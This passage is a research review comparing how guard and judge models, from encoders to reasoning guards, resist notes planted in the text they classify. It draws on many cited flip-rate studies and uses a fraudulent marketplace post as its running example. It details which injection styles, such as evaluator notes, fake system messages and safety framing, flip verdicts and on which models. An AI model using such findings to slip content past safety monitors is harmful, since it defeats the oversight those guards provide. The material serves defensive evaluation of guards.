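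An encoder's task isn't always fixed in training, either. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Jasper* describes two injection classifiers of the usual fixed-task kind, which take a single prompt and return one of two labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that also reads the names of its tasks and labels in its input. Decision models combine these properties in another way. For example, Kev-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, has a decoder backbone and receives a question along with the text, but returns only scores.

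| Guard or judge | Backbone | Output | Task described in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI-v2, the Jasper classifiers | Encoder | Scores | No |
| GLiGuard | Encoder | Scores | Yes |
| Kev-4B | Decoder | Scores | Yes |
| Biswas's prompted judge | Decoder | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | Decoder | One generated word | Yes |
| Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard | Decoder | Generated label | Yes |
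| gpt-oss-safeguard | Decoder | Generated reasoning, then a label | Yes |

The usual comparison is between the top row and one of the bottom rows, which differ from it in all three columns. The terms "classification" and "generation" also overlap in the literature. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) says Llama Guard treats moderation as sequence classification, while Zaratiana and colleagues criticize Llama Guard for turning classification into text generation. Both descriptions are accurate, since Llama Guard generates text that serves as a class label.

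### An encoder that reads its task

GLiGuard has 300 million parameters, and Fastino Labs published it in May 2026. A developer can choose among four tasks: deciding whether a text is safe, detecting whether a chatbot's reply is a refusal, assigning harm categories, and identifying jailbreak strategies. The model receives one sequence:

task 1 and its labels ‖ … ‖ task K and its labels ‖ text to judge

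A special marker token precedes each label. After the last layer, a small network ψ converts the numbers at each label's marker, h, into a score for that label:

score of label i = ψ(hᵢ)

For the card seller's post, the sequence would contain a safety task with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", followed by the post and its line about staff approval. Because the backbone is an encoder, the numbers computed at the "safe" marker depend on the whole post, including that line. In a decoder that reads the policy first, the post can't change the numbers computed for the policy's tokens, although it still affects the verdict that comes after them. This encoder therefore mixes the attacker's words with the task description more thoroughly than such a decoder does, so Pant and colleagues' question of who wrote which text applies to GLiGuard as well as Sheltron.

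The mixing lets a note affect the verdict, but the model must also have learned to act on requests. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on a public moderation dataset, with extra labels from GPT-4.1 for harm categories and jailbreak strategies. That training rewards the model for correct labels but never for following a request in the text, whereas a chat model's training constantly rewards following requests.

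GLiGuard is accurate for its size. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 0.877, against 0.894 for the best guard in the comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.825 for Llama Guard 4. On four sets of chatbot responses it scored 0.827, second to Qwen3Guard-8B's 0.841. None of these nine benchmarks tests text addressed to the guard. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words and weak detection of harmful requests framed as role-play as problems for future work, so the encoder still reacts to surface features even though its input describes the task.

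*DecisionRobust* (2026) tested 30 decision models on 374 injections and 141 other changes to the text. One of them, the 340-million-parameter GLiNER2.5-Decide, is very probably an encoder, because its name and citation place it in the family from which Fastino Labs adapted GLiGuard. Among the 24 models that were not used to choose the attacks, it was the most robust to the other changes, with an attack success rate of 11.4%. But injections got it to return the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time.

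This is the most direct evidence that an encoder can give the answer a planted instruction specifies, but it doesn't prove that the encoder is following the instruction. *DecisionRobust* selected the injections by trying them on six other models, so the rate describes attacks that had already worked elsewhere. The templates could also come after the question's instruction, not only after the text being judged, and the author of a marketplace post has no access to the question. An instruction that names the desired answer also adds that answer's words to the input, and an encoder that matches labels to text might respond to the words alone. Still, the contrast between 11.4% and 55.3% undermines the idea that an encoder's resistance to one kind of change carries over to another.

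### Fourteen models that generate no text

Subramanian gave 14 decision models the same questions, which keeps the form of the output constant. He compared them with generative judges on 150 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the correct answer, and 150 from LLMBar, where it is to pick the one that follows the user's instructions. He measured the flip rate when the worse answer in each pair ended with one of his three texts. He showed every model each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

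These models judge the quality of answers, not safety. The experiment can show which properties make a model that reads a question and a text susceptible to a note in the text, but it can't show how often such a note would flip the verdict of a fraud or toxicity guard.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that each text reversed: the note to the evaluator, the fake system message and the writer's claim to have checked the answer. The last column gives the results for the evaluator note when a checklist replaced the single question of which answer is better. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, where the makers have published them.

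| Model | Size | Evaluator note | Fake system message | Writer's claim | Evaluator note, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 27 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| d1-ultra | – | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | – | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| d1 | – | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| pplx-decider | 27 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| pplx-flash | 4.5 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Clef | 27 | 17.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
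| DReX v1.5 | 9 | 17.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| Span-02 | 26 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 23.0 |
| Jev | – | 23.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| DReX v2.0 | 35 | 27.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 22.2 |
| Kev-4B | 4 | 32.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Clef-flash | 9 | 40.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| Mercury-Decide | – | 49.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 19.8 |
| Four larger generative judges | – | 0.4–2.3 | 0.0–1.4 | 0.4–5.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B, generative | 4 | 77.3 | 42.8 | – | – |

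Fourteen of the models tested were decision models, which return scores instead of text. The evaluator note reversed at most 4.7% of the correct verdicts for five of them, and between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. The five were statistically indistinguishable from the larger generative judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning). Whether a model returns scores or generates text therefore doesn't determine whether it follows a note.

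Subramanian had no neutral note, but the writer's claim is a rough substitute. Both the note and the claim appeared in the same place and included a statement that the answer had passed a check against the solution, yet the claim reversed fewer than 5% of verdicts for 12 of the 14 models. For Jev, the note reversed 23.3% of verdicts and the claim 0.4%, so the note's effect can't be explained by the presence of an extra sentence alone. The note is also addressed to the evaluator, seems to come from someone other than the writer and includes a request for a rating, and any of these could have changed the verdicts.

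Accuracy doesn't predict resistance either. Mercury-Decide ranked third of the 14 on average accuracy and was the easiest to flip. Microsoft Decision-1 ranked seventh, and only 3.4% of its verdicts flipped. Subramanian found that two general leaderboards for decision models predict how accurately a model judges answers, but he points out that neither measures robustness.

The difficulty of the task probably accounts for some of these rates. A model that answers in one pass can't easily check a mathematical solution, so a claim that someone has verified it gives the model information it lacks. An offer of stolen card numbers is visible in the post. This may explain why Jev lost 23.3% of its verdicts here but at most 6% of its flags in Li and colleagues' moderation test, where the added texts also included claims of approval. Decision models can work well as guards. *Can the Confidence and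 Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.988 to 0.998 for decision models with at least 4 billion parameters that looked for prompt injections in 250 inputs. Those figures measure how well the models recognize injections, not how well they resist injections addressed to them.

### Two models from one base

The comparison between the two 4-billion-parameter models most favors the original argument. The evaluator note reversed 77.3% of the generative Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts and 32.2% of Kev-4B's. The fake system message reversed 42.8% and 8.8%, respectively. Without any added text, the two were about equally accurate on four of five benchmarks when Kev-4B used its checklist.

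Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B also share a base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Jared Palmer made Kev-4B by adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the original ones, and an output layer that scores the options a question offers. Qwen3.5-4B is the instruction-tuned version, which its makers trained further to do what users ask. Because the two models have the same backbone and size and received the same rubric, it is reasonable to suspect that generation adds risk.

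But Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B differ in training as well as output. Kev-4B was trained on public classification datasets, generated records of policies and rules, consumer complaints and material about developer tools. Qwen3.5-4B was trained to treat text in its prompt as requests. Subramanian's design therefore can't show whether the 45-point gap comes from the difference in training or in output.

The arithmetic of a one-word verdict suggests that training is the better candidate. Suppose a judge has to answer A or B and always writes the more probable word. It writes A when

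P(A) > P(B)

A developer who reads the probabilities instead, and never lets the model write, gets A when

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) > ½

The two conditions are equivalent, so the same model gives the same verdict in both, whether or not the text contains a note. Generating the answer therefore can't by itself make a note more effective against a judge that writes no reasoning. The equivalence is only approximate for Subramanian's judge, which also wrote down a probability that could affect the result when he averaged the two orders. Biswas's judge never wrote a verdict, and the note still reversed half of its flags, which fits this analysis.

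Generating text probably matters indirectly. A model that writes its verdict in whatever format the prompt requests must have learned to follow instructions, usually through instruction tuning. A model with an output layer for the verdict options doesn't need that training. The fake system message is a plausible example of an attack that exploits instruction tuning, because it imitated the chat format used to train Qwen's instruction-tuned models, in which system messages carry authority. It would have much less effect on a base model fine-tuned directly on classification data.

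An experiment could separate the two causes by testing a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a decision-trained model that all return scores through the same interface. Subramanian ran most of this experiment to measure accuracy, including a test of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B-Base behind Kev's interface, but he reports no injection result for that model. Such a result would be hard to interpret anyway, because the base model performed at chance on LLMBar, picking the right answer 49.9% of the time.

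The spread among the decision models is better evidence for training, though it doesn't isolate it. Fourteen models with the same kind of output lost between 0% and 49% of their verdicts, so the kind of output can't explain the range. Training data is the leading explanation, but the models also differ in size and backbone, and several makers disclose neither. Kanwat's results for guard models are also evidence for training. Qwen3Guard generates its label, as Qwen3.5-4B does, and has fewer than a sixth as many parameters, yet the most successful instruction reversed only 0.7% of its flags. Its makers had fine-tuned it only to label content. The two studies used different notes and tasks, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the wording of a note.

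### The same model with a different question

The third property, the task description, also affects the flip rate (last column of the table). In the checklist format, the model sees one answer at a time and responds to six general yes/no questions, such as whether every factual claim is correct and whether the answer stays on topic. It also responds to three to six questions that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for the request. The answer's score is the mean of the logits, ln(p / (1 − p)) for each probability p, and the answer with the higher score wins.

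With the checklist, the evaluator note reversed 4.9% of Jev's correct verdicts, down from 23.3%, and 19.8% of Mercury-Decide's, down from 49.0%. Both formats used the same weights and note, and neither involved generating text. They differed only in the questions and in how the responses were combined.

Averaging may account for part of the improvement. If a note raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.95 on one question out of ten, that question's logit rises by about 2.9, but the mean logit rises by only 0.29. A note that claims general correctness would need to influence many of the questions to have the same effect as before. The note also contained a request for the better rating of two answers, but the checklist includes no such comparison.

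The checklist isn't a reliable defense, though. Span-02 became slightly easier to flip with it (20.2% to 23.0%), and so did d1 (4.2% to 9.6%). The fake system message reversed 21.7% of DReX-Max's verdicts in the checklist format and 5.1% in the other format. A marketplace could apply the same idea by asking a guard whether a post offers payment details, whether it quotes a price for them and whether it asks buyers to make contact, instead of asking whether the post is safe. GLiGuard's design is similar, since it scores separate harm categories, and a harm category can change its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe". A note would then have to lower several scores at once. Subramanian's results suggest that operators should test such a change on the model they use before relying on it.

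### Size and skill at following instructions

A larger model can be better both at understanding a note and at recognizing that the note has no authority. The first ability could make it more likely to obey the note and the second less likely, so the effect of size isn't obvious. The effect of a warning in the task description is also unclear, because the warning protects only a model that follows it. Subramanian's rubric warned about claims inside the answers, and the larger generative judges mostly followed that warning, but Qwen3.5-4B mostly didn't.

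In the Kev family, the evaluator note reversed more correct verdicts as model size grew when the models were asked only which answer is better: 23% at 0.8 billion parameters, 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion. With the checklist, the rates fell from 42% to 24% to 16%. The fall is too large to be noise, but the rise is weak evidence. Judging by the models' accuracy, each rate rests on roughly 150 to 215 correct verdicts, so the step from 32% to 36% is well within sampling error. The smallest model also judged little better than chance and may have been too weak to make much use of the note.

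Subramanian concludes that the weakness is mainly a property of small judges, but his table only partly supports this. Within two families, the smaller model was easier to flip: 16.7% of pplx-flash's verdicts flipped, compared with 4.7% of pplx-decider's, and 40.4% of Clef-flash's flipped, compared with 17.7% of Clef's. But three decision models of the same size, 27 billion parameters, had different flip rates of 0.0%, 4.7% and 17.7%. DReX v2.0, the largest model with a published size, had a flip rate of 27.8%, higher than that of pplx-flash, which is about an eighth as large.

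*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, October 2026), a thesis on language-model judges, gives a similarly mixed answer. It reports the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 200 prompts per model. An attack succeeded if the judge's score changed by at least two points or its choice between two answers changed.

| Judge | Plain order | Order after a run of rare words | Misleading context | Adaptive search |
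|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 57.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 66.7 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 |

The two Gemma models differ almost sevenfold in size. The larger one resisted a plain order somewhat better, but the margins of error are about seven points, so the difference could be chance. Size made practically no difference against misleading context or adaptive search, an automated method that keeps altering an attack until it works. Model family mattered more, since the smaller Llama model was about 20 points harder to mislead with context than either Gemma. Maloyan attributes vulnerability to model family and alignment procedure as well as scale. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted every attack better than all three open models,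 but their makers haven't published their sizes and also trained them differently. The results include no test with neutral text, so some score changes may have had nothing to do with the instructions.

The models were also old by the time the thesis appeared. GPT-4 dates from 2023, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.2 from 2024, and Gemma 3 from early 2025. Much of the data comes from Maloyan's earlier publications. A plain order succeeded against GPT-4 in 32.4% of cases, while Subramanian's fake system message, also an order, reversed none of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts. The attacks and measures differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly, but the thesis's results can't be used to estimate how vulnerable current large judges are. They are more useful for comparing models of the same generation.

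Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with false claims, may explain the mixed effects of size and tuning. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found the tuned version more robust in 17 pairs. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, however, the median harm where tuning hurt was 0.42 on the study's scale, while the median benefit where it helped was 0.09. Tuning widened a model's margin in favor of the true answer by a median of 10.75, but it also made the model more sensitive to pressure, for a median loss of 2.67.

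The same reasoning applies to a guard with a note in its input. If m is the guard's margin in favor of the correct verdict before the note, and d is the distance the note moves it toward the other one, the verdict flips when

d > m

Instruction tuning can increase both a model's sensitivity to requests and its margin. A large model may gain enough margin to offset the extra sensitivity, while a small one may become more responsive to requests without becoming much surer of its verdicts. Qwen3.5-4B is in the size range where this second outcome seems most likely, and Biswas's judge, with 7 billion parameters, is at the edge of that range. That judge also had little margin to begin with on most of the attacks it caught.

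Fine-tuning a guard for a single task can widen its margin on that task without training it to follow instructions in general, and this may be how a small guard avoids the weakness. In Kanwat's test of five guards, planted instructions removed the smallest share of flags from the smallest guard, about a ninth of the share they removed from the largest.

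## What happens to verdicts when a guard reasons first

The scrutiny account predicts that a note will change fewer of a guard's correct verdicts when the guard reasons first. The compliance account predicts that it will change more, and the no-effect account predicts no difference. Subramanian ran GPT-5.6, one of his graders of paired answers, once without reasoning and once at medium reasoning effort.

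### GPT-5.6 with reasoning off and on

GPT-5.6 received the same rubric in both modes and returned only a verdict and a probability, so in reasoning mode it reasoned before the visible answer. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that each added text reversed, for GPT-5.6 in both modes and for two other judges. The numbers in parentheses are verdict counts, estimated from each judge's accuracy on about 300 items.

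| Judge | Reasoning | Evaluator note | Fake system message | Writer's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Off | 2.3 (6) | 0.0 (0) | 0.4 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 | On | 1.1 (3) | 0.0 (0) | 0.4 (1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 2.3 (5) | 1.4 (3) | 5.0 (11) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On | 0.4 (1) | 0.4 (1) | 1.1 (3) |

When GPT-5.6 reasoned, the evaluator note reversed three of its verdicts instead of six, as the scrutiny account predicts. But this difference could be chance, since a fair coin tossed nine times splits 6 to 3 or more unevenly about half the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the reversal rate are roughly 1.1% to 5.0% without reasoning and 0.4% to 3.2% with it. An experimenter would need about 1,800 correct verdicts in each mode, seven times as many as Subramanian had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

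Noise could also explain all nine flips. Subramanian judged each item once, and Lukassen and colleagues found that generative judges from 2026 changed up to 2.6% of their verdicts on questions with a definite answer even when the prompt stayed the same.

The pair is better evidence against a strong form of the compliance account. With reasoning on, the flip rate is unlikely to be much above 3%, so reasoning didn't make GPT-5.6 easy to flip with these notes. If the drop is real, then under a simple model where a trace either adopts a planted claim or catches it, GPT-5.6 was at least 90 times as likely to catch the claim as to adopt it. The fake system message and the writer's claim add little evidence because they reversed at most one verdict in either mode, which left reasoning almost nothing to improve.

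Reasoning did raise GPT-5.6's accuracy, from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, and from 87.8% to 89.6% on LLMBar, which tests instruction following. When Subramanian swapped the order of the two answers in JudgeBench, 9.7% of the model's verdicts changed without reasoning and 1.4% with it. The order carries no message to the judge, so this is a gain in general steadiness. If reasoning reduced the verdict changes caused by a note, some of that drop would come from this steadiness. Testing a neutral note with and without reasoning would show how much.

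### Planted citations and changes of tone

Two other tests in the same paper leave more room for reasoning to help. Subramanian used CALM, a public set of answer pairs for measuring judges' biases, in which the weaker answer gains a made-up reference to a book or a web page. The reference is a claim to authority, but it isn't addressed to the judge. He counted all the verdicts that changed in either direction on about 150 pairs.

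The book reference changed 33% of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning and 29% with it, and the web link changed 32% and 30%. At this sample size, each rate has a margin of error of about seven points, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a small benefit from reasoning. The scrutiny account predicts a small benefit when the planted text makes an assertion instead of giving a command. A harmful effect large enough to support the compliance account looks unlikely. The comparison isn't exact, because Subramanian averaged two presentation orders without reasoning but used only one with reasoning.

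In a second test, the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone. Two models checked the rewrites and found that most kept the original content. The angry tone changed 91% of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning and 86% with it, and the sad tone changed 79% and 69%. The rewrites contained no instructions, so these are cases of evasion. Reasoning helped somewhat, but tone still changed the verdict on most pairs. Turning reasoning on may therefore do little to stop an attacker who rewords a text instead of writing to the guard. However, tone matters more when judging which of two answers is better than when judging whether a post offers stolen cards.

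### A small judge with more to lose

GPT-5.6 was nearly immune to the notes from the start. Qwen3.5-4B, the small generative judge that lost 77.3% of its correct verdicts to the evaluator note, would be a far more sensitive test. Subramanian measured its accuracy with reasoning on but did not test it against the notes in that mode.

The accuracy results suggest one way reasoning could help the judge. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench and from 67.3% to 84.7% on LLMBar. A judge that can work through a problem has less need of a note saying that someone has checked the solution. Reasoning would widen its margin in favor of the right answer, so the same note would flip fewer verdicts even if the judge never recognized it as suspicious.

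A fraud guard would gain less from this mechanism, except on posts that only hint at an offer or use wording the policy covers indirectly.

Reasoning first would have serious drawbacks for a small model. Subramanian allowed 4,000 tokens of reasoning and forced a verdict if the judge hadn't finished by then. This happened for 63% of the JudgeBench items and 26% of the LLMBar items. On LLMBar, forced verdicts were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for those the model reached by itself. A note that makes the model think longer could therefore cause errors by increasing the number of forced verdicts, even if the model neither obeys nor believes the note. The median judgment also took 117 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for the decision model Kev-4B.

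### Counting a note against its writer, without reasoning

Claude Haiku 5.5 had its reasoning switched off, yet it became more accurate when Subramanian added the evaluator note to the worse answer. Its accuracy went from 74.6% to 88.1%. The published percentages fit a set of about 295 items, of which Haiku got 220 right without the note. It then lost 5 of those and corrected 45 of its 75 errors:

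correct with the note = 220 − 5 + 45 = 260, and 260 / 295 = 0.881

If Haiku had ignored the note, as the rubric told it to, its accuracy would have stayed near 74.6%. The rise means that Haiku penalized the answer containing the note instead of just discounting the note, and it did so without writing any reasoning steps in which it could have noticed that the line was out of place.

The gain doesn't show better judgment, though. Subramanian always put the note on the worse answer, so a judge that ignored the content of both answers and picked the one without a note would have scored 100%. Putting the same note on the better answer would have shown how often avoiding the note leads to a wrong verdict.

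Haiku's verdicts were also easy to sway in any direction. Swapping the order of the answers changed 29.3% of its JudgeBench verdicts, three times the rate for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Many of its errors must have been close calls, where a slight penalty for the note was enough to reverse the verdict. Close calls also make a small judge vulnerable when the note counts in the answer's favor, as it apparently did for Qwen3.5-4B. The two judges differ in which way the note pushes them, presumably because their makers trained them differently.

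When a reasoning guard writes that the seller's last line is an attempt to influence moderation, it may only be describing a reaction that would have decided the verdict even without the written reasoning.

Haiku flipped more verdicts when the writer claimed to have checked the answer (11) than when a note addressed the evaluator (5). This fits the expectation that an assertion is harder to recognize as planted than a request. Haiku also ran without reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the difference. With so few flips, the difference could be chance, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning showed the opposite order.

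### gpt-oss-safeguard under fixed framing text

Models that grade answers are only stand-ins for guards, but Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an actual guard in *Style Over Substance*, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They also tested six other language-model setups and a keyword filter. They took 600 chatbot replies from a public jailbreak benchmark, 300 harmful and 300 refusals, and added fixed text before or after each one. Six of these wrappers made a harmful reply sound responsible, and three made a refusal sound dangerous. Since the reply itself stayed the same, any change from a correct verdict to a wrong one was the judge's error. Two people checked 100 of these changes, confirmed 90 as errors and attributed the other 10 to wrong labels in the benchmark.

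The table shows flip rates on the harmful replies for three of the wrappers: a block of text that imitates a model's reasoning, a claim that the material is for a university course, and a short refusal followed by the unchanged harmful content. All values are percentages, and the noise floor is the share of items on which a judge's verdict varied across three identical runs.

| Judge | Reasons first | Noise floor | Imitated reasoning | Course framing | Token refusal |
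|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 0.3 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | No | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter rubric | No | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | No | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | No | 4.8 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Across all nine wrappers, the reasoning guard's highest flip rate was 1.2%, below its own noise floor of 1.5%. Llama Guard 4, also a purpose-built guard, missed 34 of the 277 harmful replies it had caught before the course framing was added. In three runs on the wrapped replies, 11.9% flipped every time, so an operator couldn't have fixed those errors by rerunning the guard and taking a majority vote.

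Reasoning may explain the difference. gpt-oss-safeguard had 4,000 tokens in which to think and answer, while Llama Guard 4 had 20 and the prompted judges had 16, which is only enough for a verdict. The prompted judges used the same general rubric that gpt-oss-safeguard received as its policy, and it said that a reply which refuses and then supplies harmful detail is unsafe. gpt-oss-safeguard followed this rule, but GPT-4o-mini, which wrote no reasoning, failed to apply it to a fifth of the replies it had previously caught.

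But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus wrote no reasoning either, and they applied the same warning almost as consistently as the reasoning guard. GPT-4o-mini is the exception among the prompted judges. Zhou and colleagues also got most of the improvement out of GPT-4o-mini by changing its instructions, without having it write any reasoning. A shorter rubric, which told it to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content, cut the flips caused by the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. Similarly, Jayarao and colleagues found that a detailed rubric helped their larger judges more than thinking did on safety questions.

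The study didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard with its reasoning removed, so it can't show whether the guard would have resisted injection without it. The guard's training on applying written policies is an obvious alternative explanation for its resistance.

One wrapper, a block that imitates reasoning, is directly relevant to the compliance account. Wang and colleagues argued that reasoning models confuse outside text with their own thinking. If so, the block should be especially dangerous to a guard that reasons, but it flipped none of gpt-oss-safeguard's correct verdicts on harmful replies. The test was mild, because the block only described careful deliberation and didn't conclude that the content was safe. It also imitated the reasoning of the chatbot that wrote the reply, so the guard might reasonably have treated it as part of the material it was grading.

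Claude Haiku 4.5 became stricter under two wrappers, a disclaimer and the imitated reasoning. Each wrapper moved 10 harmful replies that the model had missed to "unsafe" and none the other way. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded similarly to the evaluator note, and neither model had room to write out its reasoning. Llama Guard 4 moved 16 replies to "unsafe" and none the other way when the replies ended with a moralizing passage. But that passage called the information dangerous, so the guard may have reacted to the word "dangerous".

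### Framing and orders

None of the wrappers contained a message to the guard or a request for a verdict. They changed how a reply was presented, so they were more like the seller's claim of staff approval than his request for the label "safe". Kanwat's tests on the same guard included orders, and some had more effect. An order that named the safe label got 6 of 30 requests through, while an assertion of safety got none.

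Together, these results run against the scrutiny account's prediction that reasoning makes a request for a label easier to spot than a misleading claim. This guard resisted framing and claims almost completely but followed some orders. That fits the version of the compliance account in which a model trained to follow written policies defers to text that reads like a rule. The evidence isn't strong, because the attacks came from different experiments with different items, and there were only six requests. The same guard might also have followed far more orders without reasoning, in which case the reasoning helped.

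Reasoning also didn't protect this guard from the attacks in which Kanwat confused it about which passage to grade.

### More effort, slightly fewer flips

The gpt-oss models have a setting for reasoning effort, so varying the amount of reasoning is easier than removing it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* used gpt-oss-120b, the general model, as a guard by giving it Llama Guard's classification prompt. The model judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages attached. It also judged about 54,000 chatbot replies, first without passages and then with them attached to the request that each reply answered. The paper's flip rate is the share of all items whose verdict changed in either direction, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for notes, which count only correct verdicts that became wrong.

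Compared with low effort, high effort lowered the flip rate by about 0.5 points for requests (some 34 requests), which could be chance, and by about 1.5 points for replies (about 800 replies), which probably isn't. Among the flips on requests, high effort also reduced the share that turned a right verdict into a wrong one by 15.6% on average. Most flips on requests still went from right to wrong, and the guard continued to miss more harmful requests with the passages than without them.

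The direction of the result fits the scrutiny account, but the experiment can't count against the compliance account, because the passages contained no instruction or claim that the request was safe for a guard to adopt in its reasoning. The passages probably worked as a kind of evasion. On harmless requests, most of the flips they caused corrected false alarms, and the experimenters suggest that ordinary encyclopedia text pushes guards toward "safe" whatever the request.

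Tests of reasoning effort therefore also need a neutral note, because high effort may lower the flip rate for any added text without changing the estimated obedience.

Telling the guards to ignore any retrieved passages reduced flips about as well as extra effort did. It lowered the flip rate for three of five models on requests and for all five on replies. On requests, however, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong for four of the five models.

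### Whether the reasoning decides the verdict

On the no-effect account, the trace does not change the verdict because the model has already made its decision. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, looked for evidence of this in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that reads text and images and writes about 238 tokens before each verdict. Na had it reason five times about each input, with some randomness in the choice of words. Two independent traces led to different verdicts on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs. Trace length was almost unrelated to whether the verdict was right, with a correlation of −0.03. Na concludes that the reasoning may be largely post hoc, justifying a verdict the guard had already reached.

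The resampling rate can be written as an average over inputs. If p is the probability that the guard calls an input harmful after a freshly written trace, two traces disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

This measure is 50% for a complete toss-up and 0% when every trace ends in the same verdict. An average of 2.5% therefore means that at most 5% of the text inputs were toss-ups, and an average of 7.8% means that at most about 16% of the image inputs were. For the rest, the verdict was fairly predictable from the input.

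A predictable verdict can still depend on the trace. Two people who add up the same column of figures will nearly always get the same total, but each needs the working to get it. Resampling draws only traces that the guard is likely to write for that input, and these may all contain the same decisive step. The claim that the trace has no effect on the verdict also applies to traces the guard would rarely write, so an experimenter can test it only by replacing the trace. The missing link between trace length and accuracy is also ambiguous, because the guard may write more about difficult inputs and the extra writing may offset the difficulty.

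We also learn little about notes from this measurement, since Na's inputs contained none. Suppose every trace for the seller's post restates the claim of staff approval as fact and ends in "safe". The resampling rate for that post would be zero, even though the note had flipped the verdict through the reasoning. The rate would also be zero if every trace recognized the claim as false. A low rate is therefore consistent with either account. It does provide a noise floor for this guard, since two runs on the same text input give different verdicts about one time in forty.

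In his other comparison, Na tested whether a guard needs the trace. He trained ResponseGuard, a guard with 2 billion parameters that returns a probability in one pass, on the same examples as GuardReasoner-VL-3B but without their written reasoning. On chatbot replies, its average F1 was 77.3, against 76.6 for the reasoning guard, and it took 68 milliseconds per verdict instead of 10 seconds. On users' requests, the reasoning guard led by 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because of images. The gap was about one point on text-only requests. Na notes that the two guards also differ in their base models and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the results cast doubt on whether reasoning gives a guard much extra margin on ordinary text, and that extra margin is what might have protected Qwen3.5-4B.

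Reasoning seemed to affect the guard's scores. When Na read the probabilities behind the final label of GuardReasoner-VL-3B, 99.8% of them were practically 0 or 1. An operator who wants almost no false alarms needs scores in between to set a threshold that harmless texts rarely reach. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The same property matters when a post includes a note meant to influence the guard. If the note only lowers the score, the operator may recover the verdict by lowering the threshold, but that won't work if the guard's reasoning goes wrong and its score jumps from 1 to 0. The operator could run the guard on the post several times and look for disagreement, but that would mean repeating a 10-second check, and it would help only if some of the reasoning traces came out differently.
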